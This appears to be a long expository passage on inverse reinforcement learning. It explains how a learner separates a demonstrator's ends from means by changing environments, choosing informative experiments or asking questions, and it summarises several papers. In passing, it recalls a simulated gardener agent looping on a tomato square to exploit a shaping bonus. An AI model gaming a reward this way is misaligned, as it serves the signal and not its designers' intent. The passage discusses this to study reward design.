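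By environment 5, the learner can conclude that the key room is worth more than the cellar even when the key opens nothing. If the player had wanted the key only for the treasure, they would have gambled every time. The range of possible rewards would then have shrunk towards zero, but no number of environments could have proved that the reward was exactly zero.

The procedure needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments for d states and a permitted error of ε. The number is small because the experimenter searches all the states at once. About 16 environments are enough for 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, and about 26 are enough for a million states and the same error.

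The theorem gives the number of environments, however, and in each one the learner sees what the demonstrator would do in every state. Sixteen environments with 1,000 states each could mean 16,000 choices. The demonstrator must also never make a mistake, because a single one sends the search into the wrong half of the range. Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an experimenter could control everything, and they also study one who can only choose from a fixed set of environments.

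### Why any value function fits one environment

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and these can help the learner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a demonstrator that follows the logistic rule from the earlier examples, extended to any number of actions. They call this demonstrator entropy-regularised because maximising reward plus a bonus for varying its actions would produce the same choice probabilities.

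Let Q(s, a) be the total appeal of action a in state s, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

With noise scale σ, the probability of each action is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The value of a state is now a smoothed version of the maximum:

V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

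Taking the logarithm of the probability gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Putting in the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Suppose the learner knows σ, γ and the dynamics, and has watched long enough to know π. Only V is then unknown, and the behaviour does not restrict it at all. Any function v can replace V in the last equation, which then defines r. With this r, each term exp(Q(s, b)/σ) in the equation for V equals π(b|s) · exp(v(s)/σ). The probabilities sum to 1, so the right-hand side equals v(s). Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so v is the value function for this r, and a demonstrator with this r would behave exactly as observed.

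Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value for each state.

One possible choice is v = 0 everywhere, which gives r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s). The learner then attributes all of an action's appeal to immediate reward, so it treats every means as an end. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly make the same choice by treating the demonstrator as if it never looked ahead.

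### What a second environment adds

Reduce the game to two rooms, the cellar and the treasure room, each with a red and a green button. Red leads to the treasure room and green to the cellar, whichever room the player is in. The player presses red 88% of the time, which with σ = 1 means that red's total appeal exceeds green's by 2. Let e be how much more the player enjoys pressing red than pressing green, and D how much more they enjoy being in the treasure room than in the cellar. The learner then knows only that

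e + γD = 2

Now the experimenter swaps the wires so that red leads to the cellar, and the gap becomes e − γD. If the player presses red only 12% of the time, the gap is −2, so e = 0 and red was purely a means. If they still press it 88% of the time, e = 2 and they care only about the button. If they press it half the time, e and γD are both 1, and red was partly an end and partly a means.

Each wiring shows one combination of e and D. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which each environment identifies only part of the reward function and the parts from different environments can be combined.

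Cao and colleagues give a condition for two environments to be enough. If two reward functions both fit environment 1, the formula for r implies that their difference has the form w(s) − γE₁[w(s′)] for some function w, where E₁ is the average under that environment's dynamics. If they also fit environment 2, the same difference must equal w̃(s) − γE₂[w̃(s′)] for some w̃. The environments are different enough if

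w(s) − γE₁[w(s′) | s, a] = w̃(s) − γE₂[w̃(s′) | s, a] for every s and a

is possible only when w or w̃ is constant. In words, any change to the reward function, other than adding a constant, would alter the behaviour in at least one of the two environments. The learner then knows the reward function up to a constant. It also knows the scale, which Amin and Singh's learner could not, but only because it knows σ. Doubling σ and all the rewards together would leave every probability the same.

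Two environments can also expose a false assumption. Suppose the player's enjoyment of each button can depend on the room. The learner then has four rewards to infer, or three once we set aside the constant, but it observes four gaps, one for each combination of room and wiring. Swapping the wires should change the gap by the same amount in both rooms. If it doesn't, no single reward function fits, and perhaps the swap itself changed what the player wanted.

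### Checking the environments in advance

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this condition into one that a computer can easily check. The check uses a matrix built by placing I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side for each action a, then stacking the results for all the actions. Here T¹_a and T²_a hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. The two environments are enough if and only if the matrix's rank, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is one less than the total number of columns because of the free constant. For three environments, a similar matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1.

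The matrix contains only dynamics and discount factors, so the learner can check a planned experiment before anyone takes part. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them reached the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, where a random move to a neighbouring square sometimes replaced the intended one, changing the probability of this from 40% to 20% was enough.

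A learner can pass the check and still get a poor estimate. Suppose that, instead of swapping the wires, the experimenter makes them slightly unreliable, so that each button leads to the wrong room 5% of the time. The second gap is then e + 0.9γD, and the learner has to multiply the difference between the two gaps by 10 to get γD. If the true γD is 2 and the learner sees 100 presses under each wiring, its estimate is typically off by about 0.2 after a full swap, but by about 4 with the unreliable wires. Cao and colleagues warn that such sensitivity to error is often what matters in practice. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of their check for learners who have only estimated the dynamics.

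A learner can observe demonstrators with different patience instead of changing the dynamics. A player with γ = 0.9 has a gap of e + 0.9D, and one with γ = 0.5 has a gap of e + 0.5D, so comparing the gaps separates e from D. But the learner must assume that both players want the same things.

A learner cannot identify some rewards, however many environments it tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any part of the state that changes independently of the demonstrator's actions and the rest of the state. Someone may love sunshine, but if nothing they do affects the weather, a reward for sunny days never changes their best action. To test for that reward, an experimenter would have to offer them a way to get sunshine, such as a train ticket to the coast.

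A learner may be able to predict behaviour in a new environment without knowing the whole reward function, provided that watching the demonstrator there would add no information about the reward. In Rolland and colleagues' grid with a changeable wind, four wind patterns were enough to predict the best policy under other patterns, although the reward function was never fully identified. Similarly, in their model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, yet two environments were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third with much larger shocks to productivity.

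### Assumptions that replace a second environment

The two-button problem needs only one wiring if the learner assumes that nobody enjoys pressing buttons. Then e = 0 and γD = 2. Cao and colleagues show that when reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough, provided the actions lead to varied enough places. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A reward function learned with a separate term to absorb the effects of the dynamics let the ant develop a new crawling gait, while an ant trained by a method without that separation failed completely. For a learner trying to distinguish ends from means, though, assuming that reward depends only on the state rules out in advance that the activity A is an end.

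Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for giving up a serial novel. The formula for r then gives one equation per state, which is enough to find v. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment may be wrong.

A deadline can also replace a change in the dynamics. If the game ends before the player can enjoy the next room, the gap on the last press is just e, while the gap on earlier presses also includes the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can identify the reward function up to a constant from one environment with a deadline, if the reward does not change over time, the learner knows what the final states are worth, and the actions allow enough variety in how long the demonstrator spends in each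 state.

### Potential shaping

So far, reward has depended only on the state or on the state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, another ambiguity appears. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what happens when one adds a term of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Along any path, each step adds γΦ(s′) and the next step takes it away again after discounting, so the total comes to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. All policies with the same start lose the same amount, whatever the dynamics. Potential shaping therefore survives every change to the environment, but it never changes which policies are optimal.

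For example, let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 while the player holds the key and 0 otherwise. The added reward is 9 for picking the key up, −1 for each step of holding it and −10 for giving it up. A player who keeps the key forever gains 9 and then loses 1 per step, and those losses total 9 after discounting. A player who gives it up on the next step loses 10, which is also worth 9 after discounting. The added reward sums to zero in both cases, so a player who receives it behaves exactly like one who doesn't.

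Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only additions of this form are sure to leave the optimal policies unchanged. Designers can use such additions to reward an AI system's progress towards a goal during training without changing the best way to behave. The bonus that kept the simulated gardener looping in one tomato square was not of this form, because the gardener gained by entering the square and lost nothing by leaving.

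Potential shaping does not contradict the theorem of Cao and colleagues, because the theorem assumes that reward depends only on the state and action. To write F in that form, the learner has to average Φ(s′) over the possible next states, weighted by their probability under the current dynamics. If the dynamics change and the averaged reward stays the same, it no longer matches F. Suppose a learner assigns the player a fixed reward for pressing red, because red used to lead to the treasure. After the swap, the player still earns that reward by pressing red, but would have to press green to earn a reward for arriving in the treasure room.

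*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. They include more than potential shaping, because some changes preserve the optimal policies only under one set of dynamics. A second environment with different dynamics can rule out the latter.

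### Starting the demonstrator at X

Letting the demonstrator start with X, for instance by placing the player in the key room, may take less effort, but it changes only the state, not the dynamics. It is like giving Rosa one cartload of pumpkins instead of a delivery every morning.

If the learner already knows what the player does in every room, the new start adds nothing. Cao and colleagues assume such complete knowledge because their demonstrator visits every state repeatedly, and their rank condition does not involve starting states. Starting in the key room helps only if the player rarely or never goes there in ordinary play. Amin and Singh make the same point about learners who see only the demonstrator's path, which does not include choices in states the demonstrator never reaches. A new start can reveal these choices. But even a complete policy for one environment fits any value function,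 so the learner cannot use it to tell an end from a means without further assumptions.

Villin and colleagues count the starting state as part of the dynamics. Their demonstrators have a limited number of steps and may be unable to reach some states in time. A different start can let a demonstrator reach those states, or reach a state with more steps left, when its best action may differ.

### Letting circumstances change the environment

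Economists who study how people save, work or buy houses can seldom change the dynamics, so they look for a variable that affects what people can expect later but not what they enjoy now. They call the assumption that it has no immediate effect an exclusion restriction. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives the example of the price at which students expect to resell a textbook. A forthcoming edition can eliminate the old one's resale value next year without making it less useful this term. If students then buy fewer copies, they were buying the book partly as a means of getting cash later.

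These studies usually aim to find the discount factor, which the theorems above take as known. Swapping the wires showed that γD = 2, but an impatient player who likes the treasure room very much would behave the same way as a patient player who likes it less. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out exactly how much such choice data leave undetermined. Abbring and Daljord explain that one of Magnac and Thesmar's results implies that, without further restrictions, every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 can fit the data.

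Abbring and Daljord prove that a single exclusion restriction generally leaves a finite set of discount factors, apart from values close to 1. The set may contain more than one value, although many researchers had believed that one restriction would settle the matter. For example, suppose a change makes an option worth 5 units more next year and 5 units less the year after. With σ = 1, this raises the option's appeal by 5γ − 5γ², which is 0.8 both for γ = 0.2 and for γ = 0.8, so a very impatient person and a fairly patient one would respond identically. A second excluded variable may rule out one of these values, because the true discount factor has to fit both restrictions. One restriction is enough when the person decides only when to stop, such as when to retire.

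Magnac and Thesmar also obtained a single answer, but from a different restriction. They compare two states in which a choice now has the same advantage over next year's default option, apart from one part of its future value. Abbring and Daljord argue that this restriction is hard to check or even interpret in real cases, and that applied studies often cite the result as if it covered the simpler kind of exclusion.

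Modeling people who are especially impatient about the immediate present requires two discount factors, one for the step from now to the next period and another for every period after that. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the researcher then needs at least two exclusion restrictions. Someone who continues an activity after its later benefits disappear may have given those benefits little weight from the start.

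## How should the learner choose the next change?

Economists usually have to wait for a new edition or a new price, but a learner that can make its own changes has to decide which one to make first. Every change takes up some of the demonstrator's time. The learner usually starts with the hypotheses that fit what it has seen so far and a probability for each. For every change it could make next, it predicts what the demonstrator would do under each hypothesis. It then makes the change it expects to narrow the hypotheses most, watches what happens, updates the probabilities and repeats the process.

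### What one day in the garden can show

Rosa's end is food, gardening or food she grew herself, and suppose the learner gives each a probability of 1/3. We can measure its uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If Rosa gardens with probability p, the uncertainty about whether she will garden is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

On a free-food day, Rosa gardens with probability 0.269 if her end is food and 0.881 if it is either of the others. Averaged over the three ends, the probability is 0.677, so the learner's uncertainty about her choice is H(0.677), or 0.908 bits. Some uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew her end, because Rosa is not perfectly consistent. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.840 bits if her end is food and 0.527 if it is either of the others, for an average of 0.631 over the three ends. The learner can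 therefore expect one free-food day to provide about 0.28 bits of information about her end, which is the difference between 0.908 and 0.631.

For a day with an inedible crop, the same calculation gives 0.998 − 0.736, or about 0.26 bits. An ordinary day provides no information, because Rosa gardens with the same probability under every hypothesis. The learner began with log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so one day of either change removes about a sixth of it on average.

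The learner should therefore start with free food, if the two changes cost the same. What it should do on the second day depends on what Rosa does on the first:

| What the learner has seen | Free food | Inedible crop | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.28 bits | 0.26 bits | 0 |
| Rosa gardened on one free-food day | 0.15 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |
| Rosa rested on one free-food day | 0.22 bits | 0.13 bits | 0 |

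If she gardened on the free-food day, it is now unlikely that she gardens for food, and only the inedible crop can distinguish between the other two explanations. If she rested, the probability that she gardens for food is 0.75, and another free-food day is the better test.

Statisticians call this measure expected information gain. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to whole stretches of behaviour. For an environment E, they calculate

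gain(E) = average of [ log p(τ | r, E) − log p(τ | E) ]

Here r is a reward function drawn from the learner's current probabilities, and τ is what a demonstrator with that reward function might do in E. The first term is the log probability of τ for that demonstrator, and the second is the log probability of τ when the learner doesn't know the reward function. The learner usually can't list every reward function, so it samples some, simulates a demonstrator for each and averages the results.

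One of their experiments shows why the learner has to subtract the demonstrator's own inconsistency. An agent moved around a six-by-six grid with mud, water and lava, and the learner had to work out how bad each was. One corner was a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. Its actions there made no difference, so it acted completely at random. A learner using an earlier method, which selects the demonstrations with the least predictable actions, asked to see the agent start in jail every time and learned nothing. Likewise, if Rosa tossed a coin to decide, whatever her end was, her choice would have one bit of uncertainty but give no information about her end.

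When a demonstrator always behaves the same way in the same situation, there is no randomness to subtract, so the behaviour that is hardest to predict is also the most informative. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues) generates new environments using the entropy of behaviour, which measures this uncertainty in bits.

Bajgar and colleagues' method can choose among changes to the dynamics, but their experiments changed only the starting square. Changing the starting square cannot by itself distinguish an end from a means. The learner could still work out the penalties because it knew the dynamics, the type of each square and the rewards of two of the types. It also assumed that the demonstrator followed the logistic rule.

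### Ruling out the most reward functions

If Rosa were perfectly consistent, one day's result could rule hypotheses out completely. A day with free food or an inedible crop would rule out at least one of the three hypotheses, whatever she did, while an ordinary day would rule out none.

Amin and Singh base a method on this worst case for choosing from a fixed set of environments. The learner starts with a region containing every reward function within some range. Each result rules out the part of the region that does not fit it. For each environment, the learner finds which of the still-possible results would remove the least volume from the region. It then picks the environment for which this smallest reduction is largest.

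The method is greedy, meaning that it looks only one step ahead, so it could miss two environments that are useful only together. Amin and Singh prove that this costs little. Suppose the best possible strategy is sure to remove a volume OPT_n with n environments. The greedy learner is sure to remove at least OPT_n − ε with

B = n ln(OPT_n/ε)

environments. The proof relies on diminishing returns. An experiment never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier, because other experiments may already have cut away some of the same region. It follows that whenever the greedy learner is still short of OPT_n, some environment is sure to close at least 1/n of the gap. After B rounds, the gap is at most OPT_n · e^(−B/n). If the whole region has volume 1 and the best strategy needs 5 environments, the greedy learner needs at most 24 to come within 0.01 of it.

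The guarantee is only relative to the best strategy for the same set of environments. If no environment in the set can distinguish between two explanations, even the best strategy will not reveal which one is right.

Amin and Singh tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid where the learner could build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After building each maze, the learner saw the agent's best move from every square. From these moves, it had to work out which squares were rewarding and that the five lesser ones were worth a tenth of the main one. Checking every possible maze would have taken too long, so each round the learner compared 10 randomly generated mazes, using 1,000 sampled reward functions that still fitted the moves it had seen.

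| Mazes observed | Largest error on any square |
|---|---|
| One maze, best result | More than 5 |
| 25 random mazes, better of two methods | 0.97 |
| 16 greedily chosen mazes | 0.97 |
| 25 greedily chosen mazes | 0.27 |

The errors are averages over 20 simulations. An error of 0.97 is almost the full reward of a lesser square, so a learner with that error could mistake such a square for a stop on the way to the main one. With an error of 0.27, it can tell a lesser square from a stop. The single-maze result is the best of at least 1,000 combinations of maze and settings, and its error was still more than half of the largest reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from using many mazes, and choosing them well reduced the error enough to identify the lesser squares.

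Many reward functions still fitted the behaviour at the end, so the learner had to select one. Amin and Singh adapted a rule from Ng and Russell. It scores a reward function higher when the observed behaviour is better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. The penalty makes the learner assume that a square has no reward of its own unless behaviour in the mazes shows otherwise. If the penalty is too large, the learner assigns no reward to anything. All the methods that used several mazes had the same penalty, so it does not explain the difference between them.

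Like the binary search, the method assumes that the agent never makes a mistake and that reward depends only on the state. The learner must also know the dynamics and the discount factor.

### Looking for the costliest mistake

A learner often wants to know someone's reward function so that it can act for them, and some mistakes about it matter much more than others. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where the learner's uncertainty would do most harm. They look for the environment E that gives

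max over E of min over π of average over R of [ V*(R, E) − V(π, R, E) ]

V(π, R, E) is the total reward from following policy π in environment E when the true reward function is R, and V*(R, E) is the total from the best policy for R. The difference is the regret, the reward lost by not knowing R. In each environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest average regret over the reward functions it still considers possible. It then asks for a demonstration in an environment where even this policy has a large average regret.

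Suppose an assistant decides each day whether Rosa gardens or rests, and the three hypotheses are equally likely. On an ordinary day, gardening is best under all three, so the regret is 0. If food is free, the assistant should still choose gardening, which loses 1 only if her end is food, for an average regret of 0.33. If the crop is inedible, gardening loses 1 if her end is food or own-grown food, and resting loses 2 if her end is gardening, so the average regret is 0.67 either way. A learner that picks the change with the highest regret would therefore start with the inedible crop, although free food would give it slightly more information.

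Kleine Buening and colleagues let a learner add or move obstacles in a maze with three goal squares, worth 1 each, and strips of lava, worth −1. The learner saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and all the lava. A learner that watched the same maze three times found only the nearest goal, since the demonstrator had no reason to go further. Randomly placed obstacles did not reveal all the goals either.

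Larger tasks have too many possible reward functions for the learner to keep a probability for each. For these, Kleine Buening and colleagues infer one reward function from the demonstrations in each environment and another from all the demonstrations together. The learner then picks the environment where acting on the joint estimate would do worst on average under the separate estimates.

They tested this version in a continuous maze and on three simulated bodies, a one-legged hopper, a running "cheetah" and a swimmer. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations, either all in the original environment or spread over 5 environments (10 for the maze). A new policy then used the learned reward function in environments where nobody had demonstrated. In this table, 100 is the demonstrator's own performance and 0 is that of random behaviour:

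| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | Original environment only | Copying the behaviour directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing changes by regret helped in the maze and with the swimmer. With the hopper and the cheetah, random choice did about as well, and the gaps are within the margin of error. Varying the environment at all helped more consistently, although in the maze random variation was hardly better than none. The swimmer's movements worked so well under changed gravity and body shape that copying them beat every attempt to infer what they were for.

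The first version assumes that the demonstrator follows the logistic rule, but it can estimate how noisy the choices are. It also requires known dynamics, while the second version needs only a simulator of each environment. Both assume that reward depends only on the state, so neither can detect that Rosa enjoys gardening unless the state description includes the activity.

### Choosing where the learner knows least

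Villin and colleagues give a faster way of choosing the next change, with a guarantee for how well the learned reward function will work. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which room the player is in and which button they press, and the learner has to find the weights.

In the two-button game, the features are the enjoyment of pressing red, e, and the enjoyment of the treasure room, D. The learner can learn only e + γD from presses with the ordinary wiring and only e − γD from presses with the swapped wiring. Suppose it has seen 100 ordinary presses and 10 swapped ones. One more ordinary press would add 1% to its information about e + γD, while one more swapped press would add 10% to its information about e − γD, so the learner asks for a swapped press.

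With many features, the learner does the same calculation with matrices. For each available environment, it estimates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour there would respond to a small change in each combination of weights. It then picks the environment that would add the most information in proportion to what it already has about each combination.

The amount of information also depends on the true weights, which the learner does not know at first. A press gives more than twice as much information when the player presses red half the time as when they press it 88% of the time, because a small change in reward affects a close decision more. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, in which the learner requests demonstrations in every available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the weights, it starts choosing among the environments.

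The result is measured by transfer error, the most reward anyone would lose in any of the available environments by acting on the learned reward function. Once enough rounds have followed the warm-up, the error after n rounds is at most of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore roughly halves this upper limit. The limit depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. A learner that simply cycles through the environments has no such guarantee. If only one maze in a hundred is informative, it uses 99% of the demonstrations on the others.

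For an environment outside the available set, the limit has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term covers aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but never affected behaviour in the old ones.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three goals. A learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner taking turns did after 100, hence their figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The guarantee requires the warm-up, but the learner did better without it in these tests. With a warm-up lasting a third of the allotted demonstrations, it caught up only after about 60.

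In another experiment, they compared methods on sets of 10 artificial environments, measuring the largest loss over 1,000 new ones. When some of the 10 were much more informative than others, choosing environments by how informative they were gave a loss of 0.126 without the warm-up and 0.136 with it. The regret method of Kleine Buening and colleagues gave 0.165, using each environment in turn gave 0.196, and staying in one gave 0.244. When all 10 differed from each other about equally, choosing by information without the warm-up gave 0.029, using each in turn gave 0.032, and staying in one gave 0.182. Careful choice therefore helps most when many of the possible changes are nearly useless.

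The method assumes the learner knows the dynamics, the features and the demonstrator's noise level. If the assumed noise level is slightly wrong, the learned reward function will be slightly wrong too, and more demonstrations will not correct it. Doubling this mismatch quadruples the upper bound on the extra loss. Villin and colleagues show that the same analysis covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the objective. It would not in general cover someone who misunderstands a change to the environment, such as Rosa when she never sees the pumpkins at the back door, because no single reward function near her true one would explain her behavior both before and after the change.

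They also describe a version that picks the whole series of environments before seeing any behaviour. Its error bound is looser, but it suits changes that take months to prepare, such as a new pumpkin bed.

### Will the chosen change separate a means from an end?

The learners developed by Kleine Buening, Villin and their colleagues look for reward functions that will work in other environments. Neither method explicitly distinguishes means from ends, so the learners will separate the two only if the difference affects what someone should do, or would do, in one of the available environments. Suppose the only available changes are a larger garden and a better spade, and Rosa gardens in every case whichever hypothesis is true. The regret is then zero from the start. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when regret is zero, the average of the remaining reward functions leads to the best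 behaviour in every available environment. The learner can therefore stop without finding out why Rosa gardens. A researcher who wants to know has to include free food and inedible crops among the available changes.

The toy environment of Marklund and colleagues shows when a learner using regret will choose a separating change. Suppose the learner thinks the instrumental goal is equally likely to have a reward of −1 or 5, and knows that the terminal goal has a reward of 100. If a move from the common state succeeds only 1% of the time, a person who values the instrumental goal at 5 should stay at that goal, and one who values it at −1 should move on. Staying has the higher expected reward, but the learner still loses about 0.99 per step on average because it doesn't know which value is right. If the move always succeeds, cycling through the states earns 33 or 35 per step and is best under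 both hypotheses, so the regret is zero. The learner would therefore ask for a demonstration in the environment where the move rarely succeeds, because a demonstrator who moves on there shows that the instrumental goal was only a means.

The two groups disagree about changing a maze so that every goal is out of reach. Kleine Buening and colleagues think a demonstrator who cannot succeed reveals nothing, so they count it as an advantage that their method tends to avoid such mazes. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, the learner often chose them. The demonstrator had plenty of open space but no way to reach a goal, so it wandered at random, which showed that all the squares within reach were equally rewarding.

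Random wandering in Bajgar and colleagues' jail gave the learner no information because the learner could predict it under any reward function. In an open maze, the demonstrator might have lingered somewhere. Blocking a goal is similar to cutting the onward link, since the corridor to the goal then leads nowhere. No squares in these mazes except the goals had any reward, so the experiment could only find that the corridors were means to a goal.

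A change can give more information in total but less about the question the researcher wants to answer. Suppose the learner only wants to know whether Rosa values gardening for itself, and not whether her goal would otherwise be food of any kind or food she has grown herself. An inedible crop still gives 0.26 bits about this narrower question, but free food gives only 0.08, because it mostly helps the learner tell the two food goals apart. A learner that wants to test whether an activity is only a means should calculate the information gain for that question alone.

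The learner should also start with a nonzero probability that the key room is purely a means, with a reward of exactly zero. If it starts with a uniform distribution over all rewards between −10 and 10, that probability is zero, and no result can raise it. Amin and Singh allow the learner to measure volume with any starting probabilities, so it could assign half the probability to a reward of zero and spread the other half over the rest of the range.

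### Designing a place where goals show early

Planning researchers have studied a related problem called *goal recognition design*, in which an observer knows someone's possible destinations and alters the environment so that their route reveals the actual one as soon as possible. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) uses the example of an airport with one entrance and two gates, for domestic and international flights. Passengers for either gate can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn. The paper calls this number the worst-case distinctiveness, which is the greatest number of steps someone can take along a best route without revealing their goal. A single barrier reduces it from four to zero, because passengers then have to turn at the entrance.

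The method calculates this number by planning routes for two imaginary passengers with different destinations, counting each step they take together as very slightly shorter. The reduction is too small to draw either passenger off a shortest route, so they separate as late as they can without going out of their way. The method assumes that people take shortest routes, that each action has only one possible result, and that both the observer and the traveller can see everything.

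Keren and colleagues also require that the barriers leave the shortest route to every goal as short as it was. This spares passengers a detour, but it limits what the observer can learn about means and ends. Suppose the two possible destinations are the key room and the treasure room, and every shortest route to the treasure passes through the key room. Someone who wants the key and someone who wants the treasure will then both head for the key room, and no permitted barrier can make their routes differ before they reach it. If some equally short routes to the treasure avoid the key room, a barrier can close the ones that pass through it, and then only someone who wants the key will still go there.

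People do not reliably take the shortest route. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) had 200 people play navigation games on a small grid. A model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of their moves in the test data, while one trained on other players' moves predicted 84%. The researchers then used each model to redesign 30 grids and had another 200 people play on them. On the grids designed with the trained model, people heading for different goals generally shared fewer moves, and an algorithm could infer their goals more accurately from the first part of the route.

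## Can the learner ask instead of changing the world?

Opening a canteen for Rosa or condemning her soil would take months, and a learner may have no right to do either. Asking her "Would you still garden if all your meals were free?" takes a minute. The learner can also ask in less direct ways, and each requires it to trust Rosa about something different:

| Query | Example | What the learner has to trust |
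|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "Would you still garden if your meals were free?" | That she knows what she would do |
| Simulated demonstration | She plays a gardening game in which meals are free | That she wants the same things in the game as in life |
| Judgement on imagined behaviour | She marks each step of an invented day as good, bad or neutral | That she judges the step and not what it leads to |
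| Judgement on one altered feature | She compares two gardens that differ only in whether the pumpkins are edible | That she can tell whether the difference matters to her |
| Repeated "why" | "Why does that matter to you?" | That she knows her reasons and will give them |

A simulated demonstration is the closest of these to a real change, because the learner sees what Rosa chooses. But a gardening game has no soil to dig and no pumpkins to eat. If she enjoys digging, she has to remember to play as though the game gave her that pleasure, so her choices in the game are partly predictions too. Games work better for tasks such as driving or finding a route, where most of what matters can appear on a screen.

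The learner doesn't always need a whole demonstration. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Shen, 2018), a person completes a task once or twice and marks its subgoals, the states that every route to the goal passes through, such as the doorway between two rooms. The learner then attempts each stretch between subgoals and asks for another demonstration only of the stretches where it fails. The marked subgoals describe the task's dynamics, not whether the person values those states for themselves or only as a means. The key room in the computer game would be a subgoal whether the player loves it or hates it.

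### Judging behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which the learner asks a user about imaginary events. The learner first records random behaviour and uses it to model how the environment responds to each action. It then composes imaginary sequences of events, and the user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these marks, and the learner turns their predictions into a reward function.

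Some of the sequences contain steps on which the networks disagree. Others contain the behaviour the networks rate highest, so that the user can correct a mistaken reward before any agent acts on it. In the simulated garden where an agent looped in one tomato square, people could have seen the looping in such a sequence and marked the repeated visits as worthless. The learner also shows the user the behaviour it rates lowest and behaviour unlike anything the user has marked so far.

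To compose a sequence τ, the learner maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) is a score for how useful the user's marks would be, and p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the learner's model. The number λ sets how much realism counts. When λ is zero, the sequence may include events that could never follow one another in the real environment.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simple map with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner. Learners that asked only about behaviour the agent had produced learned nothing about the trap, and when their agents later started in the upper right corner, 75% of them failed. With ReQueST, the learner asked about imaginary visits to the trap, learned to classify every unsafe state correctly and produced an agent that never entered one. This worked only when the imagined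 sequences were unrealistic. In a car-racing game, realistic sequences worked best, and Reddy and colleagues note that people may find unrealistic ones hard to interpret.

To separate a means from an end, a learner needs some unrealistic sequences, such as one in which the player picks up the key after the treasure room has vanished. If the treasure room is still there, a person may mark picking up the key as good because it leads to the treasure. The learner would then mistake the value function for the reward function, as in the proof by Marklund and colleagues. The ReQueST experiments could not reveal this mistake, because the users were programs that marked every step according to its true reward.

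### Finding out which features matter

Before asking whether something is a means or an end, a learner may need to know whether the demonstrator responds to it at all. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving. If the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the program may learn to brake only when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road. When the dashboard is hidden, the program learns to watch for pedestrians instead.

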